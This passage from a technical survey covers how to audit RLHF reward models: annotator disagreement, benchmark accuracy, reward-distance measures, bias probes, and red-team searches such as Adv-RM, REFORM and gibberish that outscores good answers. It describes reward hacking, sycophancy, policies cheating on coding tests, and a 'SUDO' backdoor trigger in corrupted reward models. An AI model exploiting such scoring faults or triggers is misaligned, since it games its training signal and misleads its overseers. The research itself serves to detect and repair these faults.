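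The results are less decisive for preference pairs than for ratings. A psychiatrist who scores every response one point lower than a colleague would still prefer the same response in each pair, but the difference lowers the intraclass correlation. Strictness doesn't explain all the disagreement, however. The correlation between scores for empathy and for boundaries was 0.90 for one psychiatrist and 0.05 for another, so they probably weighed the qualities differently. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't show how much of the remaining variation was noise.

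In *MATRI* (2026), three medical professionals also agreed poorly on how well a maternal-health assistant's responses communicated. The paper attributes this to the subjectivity of judging tone, clarity and alarmism, but no two professionals rated more than 39 of the same responses.

### What to report about disagreement

An audit report should include the individual labels before aggregation, with an anonymous code for each annotator and a flag on repeated judgements. Without these, nobody outside the company can distinguish an annotator's own inconsistency from disagreement between annotators.

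Agreement figures should allow for chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) criticises an influential RLHF paper by Ouyang and colleagues for reporting only that annotators agreed 72% to 77% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so 75% agreement is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kraus and Kroll recommend Cohen's kappa for two annotators, Fleiss' kappa when several annotators label every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when each labels only some. All three correct for chance, but they don't separate noise from lasting differences between annotators.

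The report should give annotator agreement separately for each topic and each quality judged, since an overall average would have hidden the psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries. It should also state how many annotators the developer used, how it recruited and trained them, and which relevant groups were missing. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start, so a developer can see which approach each label reflects.

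The rule for ties changes both the agreement figures and the scores. Suppose 40 annotators prefer A, 30 prefer B and 30 see no difference. Dropping the ties gives A 57% of the remaining labels and a reward gap of 0.29. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives A 55% and a gap of 0.20. Forcing everyone to choose could give A anywhere from 40% to 70%, because the 30 indifferent annotators would answer at random or follow a habit such as picking the longer response.

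With this information, an auditor can judge each topic separately. Disagreement is more likely to be noise if people contradict themselves nearly as often as they contradict others, and if clearer instructions or more time bring their answers together. Fitting a single score to all the labels is then reasonable, provided the errors aren't biased in one direction. If people repeat their own answers, differ from one another and give reasons that better instructions wouldn't change, the disagreement is information, and the developer should have to justify any rule that overrides the minority. Sometimes, as with the reply to "Hello", people may have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding such labels or giving them less weight.

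## Tests of a reward model on fixed data

Developers usually judge a reward model by training a policy on it and looking at what the policy writes. One reason to test the reward model by itself first, on a fixed set of prompts and responses, is that this takes less computation. A benchmark of 1,865 prompts with about four responses each requires roughly 7,500 scores. Even the modest training run of Baldo and colleagues required about 100,000 scores, as well as the computation to generate the responses and update the policy.

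Policy training also makes it hard to separate errors in the reward from errors in training. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a policy can turn out badly because the training algorithm failed, even if the reward was right, and can turn out well even if the reward was wrong. Suppose a user ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A policy that can reach A will choose it, so the error will go unnoticed. If A becomes unavailable after release, the same reward will lead the policy to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

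Tests on fixed data can also be run early, because they don't require training a policy. OpenAI found the reward signal behind its models' references to goblins by comparing scores, but only after release. It could have made the same comparison much earlier if anyone had thought to check for them.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, share these criticisms of policy training but are equally critical of test sets. A test set can only show that a reward is accurate on the kind of data in the set, and optimisation moves the policy away from that data. The value of a fixed test therefore depends heavily on which responses it includes.

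### Accuracy on questions with a right answer

In an accuracy test, the auditor counts how often the reward model gives its highest score to a response already known to be the best. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of this kind with 1,865 prompts. In five of its six domains, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them.

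| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the correct answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a harmful request | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question that the user asked | 98.4 |
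| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | 81.2 |

The wrong responses vary in how natural they are. In mathematics, they are real mistakes by language models. For factuality, Malik and colleagues also told some models to include subtle errors, and kept a response only if two other language models agreed on whether it was accurate. For focus, they had a language model alter the prompt slightly, so that the wrong responses answer a different question. One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong response describes the bombings' effect on the environment. Reward models rarely score such a response above the correct one.

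The Ties domain has a different scoring rule because its questions have many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and the rest on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives red 3.0, green 2.6, indigo 1.2 and brown 0.9. It passes the first part because brown comes last, but fails the second because indigo beats brown by only 0.3 while red beats indigo by 1.8. Accuracy alone would not reveal that a policy trained on these scores would gain six times as much reward by switching from indigo to red as by correcting brown to indigo.

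The highest average in the paper is 84.1, for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. That model still led the public leaderboard when Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) wrote *One Bias After Another*, and only about five points separated the top five models. Leading models on the original RewardBench, which is easier, scored at least 20 points lower on the new test.

Small differences in score on this benchmark mean little. The precise instruction following domain has only 160 prompts, so the top model's score there has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each of those 160 prompts counts about three times as much as a prompt in the focus domain. Scores on this benchmark also can't be compared directly with accuracy on pairs. A reward model that ranked the right response above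 each wrong one 87% of the time would pick the right one out of four only 66% of the time, if the three comparisons were independent.

The average can also hide large differences in what a reward model has learned. Malik and colleagues fitted two reward models, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter network but using different datasets. The first scored 93.7 for focus and 62.9 for factuality, and the second scored 71.3 and 74.3. Their averages were close, at 66.7 and 63.5. An auditor of a medical chatbot would have good reason to prefer the second model despite its lower average, because it scored higher for factuality.

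Malik and colleagues chose questions with right answers because preferences are subjective, so the benchmark mostly avoids the contested pairs at the centre of the first dispute. One exception is a safety prompt that asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, where the response labelled correct is a refusal. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and refusals were a common cause of disagreement in the MultiPref dataset. For such prompts, "accuracy" means agreement with the benchmark's policy on refusals.

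Developers can also tune their models to a published test. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new benchmarks matched more closely among reward models they had trained than among other developers' models. They take this as a possible sign that some developers had tuned to the old benchmark. The same could now happen with the new one. Accuracy is still a useful minimum requirement for a reward model, whether or not a higher score leads to a better policy.

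### Measuring the distance from a reference reward

Accuracy tests check individual choices. If the true reward function is known, an auditor can instead measure how far the whole learned function is from it. Subtracting one set of scores from the other doesn't work, because two reward functions can have very different values and still rank every policy in the same order.

Gleave and colleagues designed a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to deal with this. They had in mind agents that take many steps, such as a robot crossing a maze, with a reward for each step. EPIC has three stages:

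1. Remove differences that can't change the ranking of policies. For example, someone could assign a number Φ to every position and add γΦ(next position) − Φ(current position) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a whole route, these additions cancel out except for a term that depends on the starting position, so no policy gains an advantage over another. EPIC converts each reward function R into a standard version in which any such additions disappear:

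   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s is the current position, a is the action, and s′ is the next position. Capital letters stand for positions and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws.

2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen collection of steps, called the coverage distribution. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't affect a correlation, so this removes differences of scale.

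3. Convert the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

When a language model writes a single response and the episode ends, the first stage amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score. This removes the constant that the usual fitting loss leaves undetermined. Suppose one reward model gives four responses to the egg question scores of 1.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, and another gives them 13, 11.8, 11 and 10.6. After subtracting the averages, the second set is double the first, so the distance is 0. If the second model instead gave the first model's scores with the top two swapped, the correlation would be 0.57 and the distance 0.46.

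Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits policy regret, the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the size of the true reward function, and K measures how well the test data covers what the optimised policies do. If a policy takes some step 50 times as often as that step appears in the data, K is at least 50. This dependence on coverage is a serious weakness for language models. If a response like the 400-word Response C made up one in a thousand test responses but nearly all of the optimised policy's output, K would be about 1,000. Even with a distance of 0.01, the formula would then allow a loss of at least 160‖R‖, which is no guarantee.

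In a simulated maze, a learned reward's distance from the true reward was a good predictor of how well policies trained on it performed. Two learned rewards, one fitted to preferences, were within 0.1 of the true reward. Policies trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Two other learned rewards were at least 0.4 away, and policies trained on them scored −27.3 and −30.7.

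The researchers also built a reward called Mirage to make the test fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a false goal on the far side of a wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal. On data from an expert that went straight to the real goal, Mirage's measured distance from the true reward was 0.00005, the same as the true reward's distance from itself. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Only data from a mixture of expert and random movements, which sometimes strayed near the false goal, revealed the problem, with a distance of 0.40. Gleave and colleagues recommend data that covers all plausible steps, and note that testing a reward by training a policy also misses errors in anything the policy doesn't do during the test.

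Skalse and colleagues, including Gleave, later showed that EPIC's guarantees fall short even with good coverage. The limit on regret depends on the size of the whole reward function, which can be far larger than the difference in reward between the best and worst policies. Suppose that difference is 1, but the reward function has a size of 100. A limit of 5% of that size would allow a loss of 5, when the largest possible loss is 1. A large distance can also be a false alarm, because EPIC gives a positive distance to some pairs of rewards that rank all policies identically.

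Skalse and colleagues propose STARC, a family of measures that remove one more harmless difference. STARC treats two rewards as equal if they differ only in how they spread their values over the possible results of an action and have the same average. It then scales the rewards to a common size and measures the distance between them. They prove that this distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, relative to what policies can gain or lose, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC measure had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

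Those environments had only 32 states, and the proofs assume a finite number. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, the researchers had to estimate the distance by sampling. Two equivalent rewards had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0, though the method still put five rewards in the expected order. An auditor could use such estimates to compare reward models but not to set a pass mark.

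Both measures need a reference reward, which Gleave and colleagues accept is rarely available outside benchmarks. There is certainly none for advice and creative writing, the main uses of preference reward models. They suggest fitting a stand-in to a large human dataset. If the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward, any reward model's distance from the true reward is at most 0.1 more than its distance from the stand-in. But for open-ended writing, nobody knows how far the stand-in is from the true reward. They also suggest grouping reward models made by different methods, reasoning that a large group is more likely to be right. A large group would be weak evidence if its models were all fitted to data in which people chose the longer response, since they could all have learned the same bonus for length.

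### Changing one feature at a time

An auditor can test for bias without a reference reward. The auditor takes a response, changes one feature that shouldn't matter, and checks whether the score changes. The auditor only needs to know that the two versions are equally good, or that both are better than some third response.

Fein and colleagues ran such tests on five reward models. Four were recent, including the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2, and the fifth was an older model based on a network called DeBERTa. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, so they could tell when a bias led a model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

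| Bias | What the researchers varied | Result | Did a linear correction reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The length of a correct maths answer | The older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them | Yes |
| Uncertainty | Whether the answer began "I'm not entirely sure" | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged | Yes |
| Position | Where the correct option came in a list | Results varied by 2% to 28% between positions | Yes, in three models |
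| Agreement with the user | Whether the user suggested a wrong answer | Models favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time | Not without side effects |
| Model style | How typical the text was of a given language model | Weak correlations with the score, averaging about 0.1 | No |

For the length test, a language model wrote a correct and an incorrect answer to each school maths problem, both averaging under 200 words. It then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is short or long. Several newer reward models chose the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for long responses. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not fit the same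 models to uncurated data to confirm it.

Correlating scores with length would have missed this reversal. Across the responses in RewardBench 2, the leading Skywork model's scores have a correlation of 0.27 with length. Longer responses are often better, so this correlation doesn't prove bias. An auditor who relied on it alone might conclude that the model favours long responses and try to correct it further, which would make its actual bias worse. The maths test avoids this confusion by holding correctness fixed.

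A developer might reasonably want a direct correct answer to score above a hedged one, and Fein and colleagues also treat that as the right order. But a hedged correct answer should still score above a confident wrong one. All five models also scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, so training a policy on their scores would reward it for sounding confident when it was wrong.

To test agreement with the user, the researchers kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion, so that a lack of knowledge couldn't explain later errors. They then added a wrong suggestion to the prompt. The leading Skywork model switched to the user's wrong answer in 31% of cases, and a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI did so in 58%.

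The evidence on model style is weaker. Fein and colleagues measured how likely each response was under one language model compared with several others, and correlated this relative likelihood with the reward. They didn't control for quality, so a positive correlation could mean that the language model tends to write well.

The linear correction works on the reward model's activations, the list of numbers that it computes internally before producing a score. For length, the researchers averaged the activations for long correct answers and for short ones, and took the difference as the "length direction". They then removed the part of each response's activations that lay along this direction. If p is the direction, scaled to length one, and h is the list of activations, the corrected version is

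h − (p · h)p

The corrections require no retraining and only a few labelled examples. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and did not change with the uncertainty correction. Fein and colleagues describe the corrected models as no worse than the originals, but their statistical test allowed a loss of up to five points, about the spread in scores among the top five models on the leaderboard.

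The method fails when a bias shares a direction with something useful. Removing the direction for agreement made reward models less likely to endorse a user's wrong answer, but also less likely to endorse a right one. Even a bias that the method can reduce may need only a partial correction. In another test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. The confidence level that the leading Skywork model preferred correlated at 0.35 with whether the model had picked the right answer. Completely removing the confidence directions reduced this correlation to 0.13, while removing half left it at 0.35.

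### A bias that no annotator had

A reward model can learn a bias that its annotators don't share. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* by training a language model to link quality with an irrelevant feature. When a prompt contained "can you", the model wrote either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. They collected four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the top response with the bottom one as preference data.

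In 41% of the pairs, the chosen response mentioned "AI" and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse occurred in only 0.12%. But when GPT-4.1 compared responses with similar content, it chose the version without "AI" 79% of the time. People who labelled responses from the same model produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%.

The researchers then tested the reward model fitted to this data on matched pairs of responses to 1,000 new prompts. The responses in each pair had similar content, but only one mentioned "AI". The reward model scored that response higher 76.9% of the time, with an average score of 5.84 compared with 5.23 for the other. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.61 corresponds to annotators choosing the "AI" version about 65% of the time, although the judge that supplied the labels usually chose the other one. Inspecting the labels one by one would not have revealed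 the problem, because each label correctly identified the better response.

Matched pairs can also miss a bias. Hahm and colleagues ran the same test on four reward models from other developers, and all four gave higher scores to responses without "AI". Yet when the researchers used these models to pick the best of several responses from the original language model, the share mentioning "AI" still rose. The reward models were selecting better responses, and that language model's better responses tended to mention "AI". Because a matched pair holds quality fixed, it can't reveal a bias that arises from a feature's association with quality. An auditor should therefore also take the policy's own responses, compare the scores of those with and without the feature, and check whether the feature tends to appear in better-written responses.

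The researchers created this link between quality and habit on purpose, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces one. Such a link wouldn't have to affect much of the data, since in a further experiment the bias grew when only 5% of the preference pairs had a chosen response with the habit and a rejected one without it.

### Searching for patterns across many responses

Matched pairs only test for biases that someone has already thought of. Other methods look for patterns in a large number of scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses in an Anthropic preference dataset of 160,800 pairs for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. They then used regression to estimate how much each feature adds to the score:

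score = prompt constant + sum of β for each feature present + error

The coefficient β is the feature's "imprint". If β is 2 for harmlessness, a harmless response scores 2 points more than a harmful one with the same other features. Revel and colleagues compared a reward model fitted to the Anthropic data with an earlier version that hadn't been. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, on scores that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. This suggests that fitting taught the model roughly what its developers intended, although the fitted model still gave eloquent responses higher scores.

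The later model still ranked 26% of pairs against the human label, including 8% where the earlier version had agreed with the label. Some of these labels may have been wrong. Among pairs where GPT-4 Turbo found a difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, it agreed with the human label 86% of the time when both versions of the reward model did, but only 34% of the time when neither did. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model, which were trained independently, therefore often both disagreed with the annotator. They could both have been right, or they could have shared a bias from similar training text, which Revel and colleagues couldn't examine.

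They also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model then agreed with the human label on 71% of pairs, down from 74%. Sentiment was the only feature with a significant effect. The odds that a correct ranking became wrong rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive.

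These coefficients depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, and Revel and colleagues found that other language models sometimes labelled the same text differently. A feature missing from the list of 19 can also distort the coefficients of those on it. For instance, if harmless responses in the dataset also tended to be shorter, part of the harmlessness coefficient might reflect a preference for brevity. The reward models were old and small (435 million parameters), so the figures are weak evidence about current models. The method is still an easy way to choose which features to test with matched pairs.

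Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did not need a list of features because they tested every possible one-token reply. They gave ten leading open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary, which ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The search could not miss a high-scoring reply to this prompt, provided the reply was one token long.

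The models differed widely, even when they came from the same developer. One ranked "LOVE" first and another "freedom". The first gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the second gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both placed words for gay or Black people near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of safety datasets, so the models learn to penalise the words themselves. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, after allowing for how positive they were. For the prompt about the "best" thing, however, the effect was significant in only two of the ten models.

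The researchers compared the scores with a human ranking from a website where more than 12,000 people had chosen between pairs of things, people and concepts. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the reward models' agreement with the human ranking averaged 0.29, while their agreement with one another averaged 0.55. People ranked "Black people" around 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the models' average ranking was 6,591st.

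The website's users weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and could look up more context. Developers usually fit reward models on long responses, so a one-word reply may score low partly because its format is unusual. That can't easily explain why a model would rank one group of people far below another, and an auditor could follow up by scoring full-length responses that differ only in the group they mention. Trying every reply of even two or three tokens is impractical, so testing longer responses requires a guided search.

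### Looking inside the reward model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to detect unreliable rankings from a reward model's activations. It calls a preference unstable if the model ranks a pair correctly but reverses the ranking after a change that preserves both the meaning and the human preference. The paper uses three kinds of change. The first uses a language model to replace the words that affect the score most with synonyms. The second adds a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one. The third adds a trigger word such as "SUDO" to the prompt, which can reverse the ranking in a reward model deliberately corrupted during training.

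The detector uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. In ordinary activations, many concepts share the same numbers. The autoencoder tends to separate them, so a single feature may respond mainly to reassuring language, for example. The method averages each feature over all the tokens in each response, then passes the difference between the two responses' averages to a small classifier, which predicts whether someone has altered the pair in a way that reverses the ranking.

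The altered pairs activated a distinct set of features, and the classifier detected these pairs much better from the autoencoder's features than from the ordinary activations. Suppressing the unusually active features also corrected many of the reversed rankings without retraining the reward model. An auditor could use the classifier to flag suspicious comparisons for a person to check.

Some of the changes are less neutral than the definition requires. One added phrase warns that the response "may be harmful or misleading", and a person who read that under a correct answer might well trust it less, so a reversal there isn't clearly the reward model's mistake. The classifier also learns from examples of altered pairs, so it may not recognise a kind of change that its developers never produced. Finally, the method needs access to the reward model's activations, which an outside auditor who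 can only submit text and receive scores doesn't have.

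## Red-teaming: searching for responses that are scored wrongly

The exhaustive search by Christian and colleagues was practical only for one-token replies. To find full-length responses that a reward model scores wrongly, auditors usually train or steer a language model to write them. Unlike the tests by Fein and colleagues, this kind of search can find faults that nobody had suspected.

### What counts as a find

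Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, count a search as successful if it produces two responses to the same prompt, y₁ and y₂, such that

reward(y₁) > reward(y₂), while gold reward(y₁) < gold reward(y₂)

In the egg example, the reward model gave the long, inaccurate Response C a score of 2.1 and the better Response B a score of 1.5, so the pair is a successful find.

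Two responses of nearly equal quality can meet this definition by chance. Bukharin and colleagues added a stricter definition for experiments in which a larger reward model supplies the gold reward. The reward model must score the response above its average for that prompt, while the gold reward must be more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. If gold rewards follow a normal distribution, only about one ordinary response in 40 is that bad. Replacing words with synonyms produced wrongly scored responses on 18.8% of test prompts under the looser definition and on none under the stricter one.

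A high score alone doesn't show that the reward model is wrong, because the response may deserve it. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model for three times the training length that gave the best results. The policy often still wrote good responses, with small quirks such as too much formatting. Auditors need a separate judge, either a person or another model, to tell these quirks from real faults.

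A judge that shares the reward model's fault will miss it. If both score long answers too highly, both can rank a longer, worse answer above a better one, and the auditor won't record an error. If the judge has a fault that the reward model doesn't, searching for pairs on which they disagree will also turn up the judge's mistakes, which the auditor would wrongly count as the reward model's. A judge that wasn't used in the search should therefore confirm the errors, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.

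If people would split 60 to 40 over two responses, a reward model that gives the higher score to the response preferred by the 40% has not clearly made a mistake. A red-team example is convincing evidence of a scoring error when nearly everyone would agree that the higher-scoring response is worse.

### Adv-RM: using one reward model to find faults in another

The method that Bukharin and colleagues developed, Adv-RM, uses a target, which is the reward model under test, and a comparison model, which is another reward model. It has three steps:

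1. Rescale both models' scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Train a policy to write responses that the target scores highly and the comparison model scores poorly. When the target's score is above its average for ordinary responses to the prompt, the policy's reward is the target's score minus λ times the comparison model's score. Otherwise the policy gets a much lower reward.
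3. Keep only responses that the target scores above that average and on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary responses. The cut-off is again 1.96 standard deviations.

The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. Suppose the target model scores one response 3 and the comparison model scores it 1, while a second response gets 1 and −1. The scores differ by 2 in both cases, but both models score the first response as good. With λ = 10, the policy's reward is 3 − 10 × 1 = −7 for the first response and 1 − 10 × (−1) = 11 for the second. The large weight therefore directs the search towards responses that at least one model scores as bad.

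Every part of the method contributed to its success. In a test with a known gold reward, the full method succeeded 92.9% of the time under the strict definition. The rate fell to 73.3% without the filter, to 16.4% with equal weights on the two models, and to zero without the requirement that the target's score be above average.

Reward models and annotators disagree for different reasons. Reward models disagree about a response when their training data doesn't determine how to score it, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with models that differed only in random seed. Annotators disagree when they want different things or make mistakes. Nearly everyone would mark down an answer about eggs that had no punctuation, but two reward models might score it very differently if their training data contained nothing like it. People differ over the two-word answer "Ten minutes", yet two reward models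 fitted to the same labels may give it similar, middling scores. More preference data should reduce disagreement between the models, but it won't resolve disagreement between annotators.

Disagreement between models is also a poor guide to quality except at the extremes. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the size of the disagreement and the gold reward among ordinary responses, but a correlation of −0.70 among the responses that their search produced.

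### What Adv-RM found

Bukharin and colleagues first tested Adv-RM on reward models fitted to labels from a larger reward model, which also served as the gold reward. The target and the comparison model differed only in the random order of their training data. Adv-RM found a wrongly scored response for all 128 test prompts, even under the strict definition. The ordinary over-optimised policy, trained for three times too long, found one for about 8% of prompts under the looser definition.

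They then searched three leading public reward models. The paper puts the success rate at over 80%, though the human judges' figure for one model was slightly lower:

| Reward model | Fault found | Adv-RM, human judges | Over-optimised policy, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | High scores for repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% | 99% | 99% |
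| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | High scores for long text with gibberish in the middle | 83% | 24% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | High scores for text without punctuation | 79% | 18% | 76% | 82% |

The four human judges did not know which method had produced each response. They judged 50 samples per method, so the human percentages below 100 have margins of error of 10 to 12 points. The gap between Adv-RM and the over-optimised policy is much larger than these margins.

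The choice of judge made a big difference for the 70-billion-parameter model, where Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the finds. Bukharin and colleagues warn that text that misleads a reward model may also mislead a language model acting as judge. A shared fault is a plausible explanation, since this reward model was the only one of the three built on a Llama network. An auditor who relied on Llama 405B alone would have concluded that the reward model was fairly robust.

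Faults found in one reward model seldom carried over to another. The researchers saw some weak transfer to the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models, so auditors need to search each reward model separately.

To repair a reward model, they paired each response the search had found with an ordinary response that the model had scored above average, and labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, fitted a new reward model from scratch and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies could then train for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began, and accuracy on the original RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. The complete process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

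Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the pairs were too similar to one another. Nobody checked the labels on the added pairs. Human judges rejected about a fifth of the apparent scoring errors found in the 340-billion-parameter model. If a similar share of the added pairs came from responses that had been scored correctly, some of the new labels would be wrong.

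### Faults that both models share

Adv-RM can't find a fault that the target and the comparison model share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose both models reward length, and they give Response C scores of 2.1 and 2.0, respectively. With λ = 10, the search policy's reward for C is 2.1 − 10 × 2.0 = −17.9, so training steers the policy away from responses like C, which the auditor needs to see.

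*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that this happens. The method trains a policy to exploit a single reward model while a classifier learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's activations. The policy also earns reward for escaping detection, which pushes it to keep finding new exploits. The classifier then reduces the reward for suspicious responses during ordinary policy training.

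With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, this method reduced sycophancy (agreement with users who wrongly dispute a correct answer) to 36.4%, compared with 47.6% for Adv-RM. In coding tasks, the policy cheated on the tests 18.4% of the time with this method and 36.4% with Adv-RM. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models learned from the same data.

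Part of the difference in results comes from how each method uses the wrongly scored responses it finds. Beigi and colleagues also tried fitting a new reward model to the responses they had found, without using the classifier during policy training, which is closer to what Adv-RM does. Sycophancy was then 43.1% and cheating 32.3%. Finding better examples therefore accounts for about four points of the improvement on each measure, and using the classifier during training accounts for the rest. This modestly supports the claim that a search based on disagreement between reward models misses the faults they share.

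### REFORM: searching in both directions

Adv-RM looks only for bad responses with high scores. A reward model can also give a good response a low score, which would train a policy to stop writing such responses. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use REFORM to search for both kinds of error in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*.

REFORM searches for wrongly scored responses by using the reward model to choose each token. To find a good response with a low score, it starts from a policy trained to write preferred responses. At each step, it takes the policy's five most likely next tokens and picks the one that gives the text so far the lowest reward, with an adjustment intended to keep the writing fluent. The response should still be good because every candidate token comes from this policy. To find a bad response with a high score, REFORM starts from a policy trained on reversed preference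 labels and picks tokens that raise the reward. Developers fit reward models to complete responses, so scores for partial ones are only a rough guide.

Pathmanathan and Huang fitted 7-billion-parameter reward models to an Anthropic dataset of 42,537 helpfulness and harmlessness pairs and to BeaverTails, a safety dataset of about 75,000 pairs. Using 512 test pairs from each dataset, they searched for new responses that the models scored wrongly, either a good response that scored below the pair's rejected response or a bad one that scored above its preferred response. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether each new response was about as harmful or harmless as the original.

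REFORM was better at finding good responses with low scores than either random edits or a method that asks a language model to vary a list of attributes, both of which mostly failed at this task. For bad responses with high scores, REFORM had no clear advantage, and its coverage was weaker. This is a significant weakness for an audit, because these are the responses that a policy learns to exploit. REFORM found more wrongly scored responses when it considered ten or more candidate tokens at each step, but the text became less readable, so the researchers kept the limit at five.

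One wrongly scored example also shows why a dataset's labels can't always serve as the gold reward. The prompt asked how to attack a financial institution's computers. A clumsy refusal with capital letters scattered through it scored −1.2, while two responses that complied scored 3.3 and 2.1. The refusal was the only harmless response, yet the dataset's preferred response was one of the harmful ones.

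To repair the reward models, Pathmanathan and Huang created new versions of the responses in the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which they expected to influence fitting the most. Adding the wrongly scored versions to the training data increased its size by about 10%. On average, the new reward models were less affected by padding, repetition and misspelling, but they were no less affected by capitalising harmful words. Their accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails.

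Those results came from training a new reward model on all the data. Further training the old BeaverTails model on only the responses found by red-teaming reduced its accuracy to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

### Nonsense that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model on 10,000 prompts to write nonsense that a reward model would score highly. The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. The trained model then wrote eight responses to each of 100 prompts from a different dataset. Each of the 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The nonsense averaged 43.8, and GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5.

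As a control, the researchers also scored random sequences of tokens. These averaged −3.4, and none outscored the GPT-5 answer. The reward model therefore doesn't give high scores to nonsense in general, and a test with only random text would have missed the fault that the deliberate search found. A similar reward model built on a Qwen network had the same weakness.

The judge is almost certainly right here, because the text is obviously nonsense. The error is also large. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 26.3 means that fewer than one annotator in 200 billion would prefer the GPT-5 answer. The practical risk is harder to assess, because a policy that starts out writing fluent text and is penalized for drifting from it may never write anything like these responses.

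### ARES: when the policy and the reward model fail together

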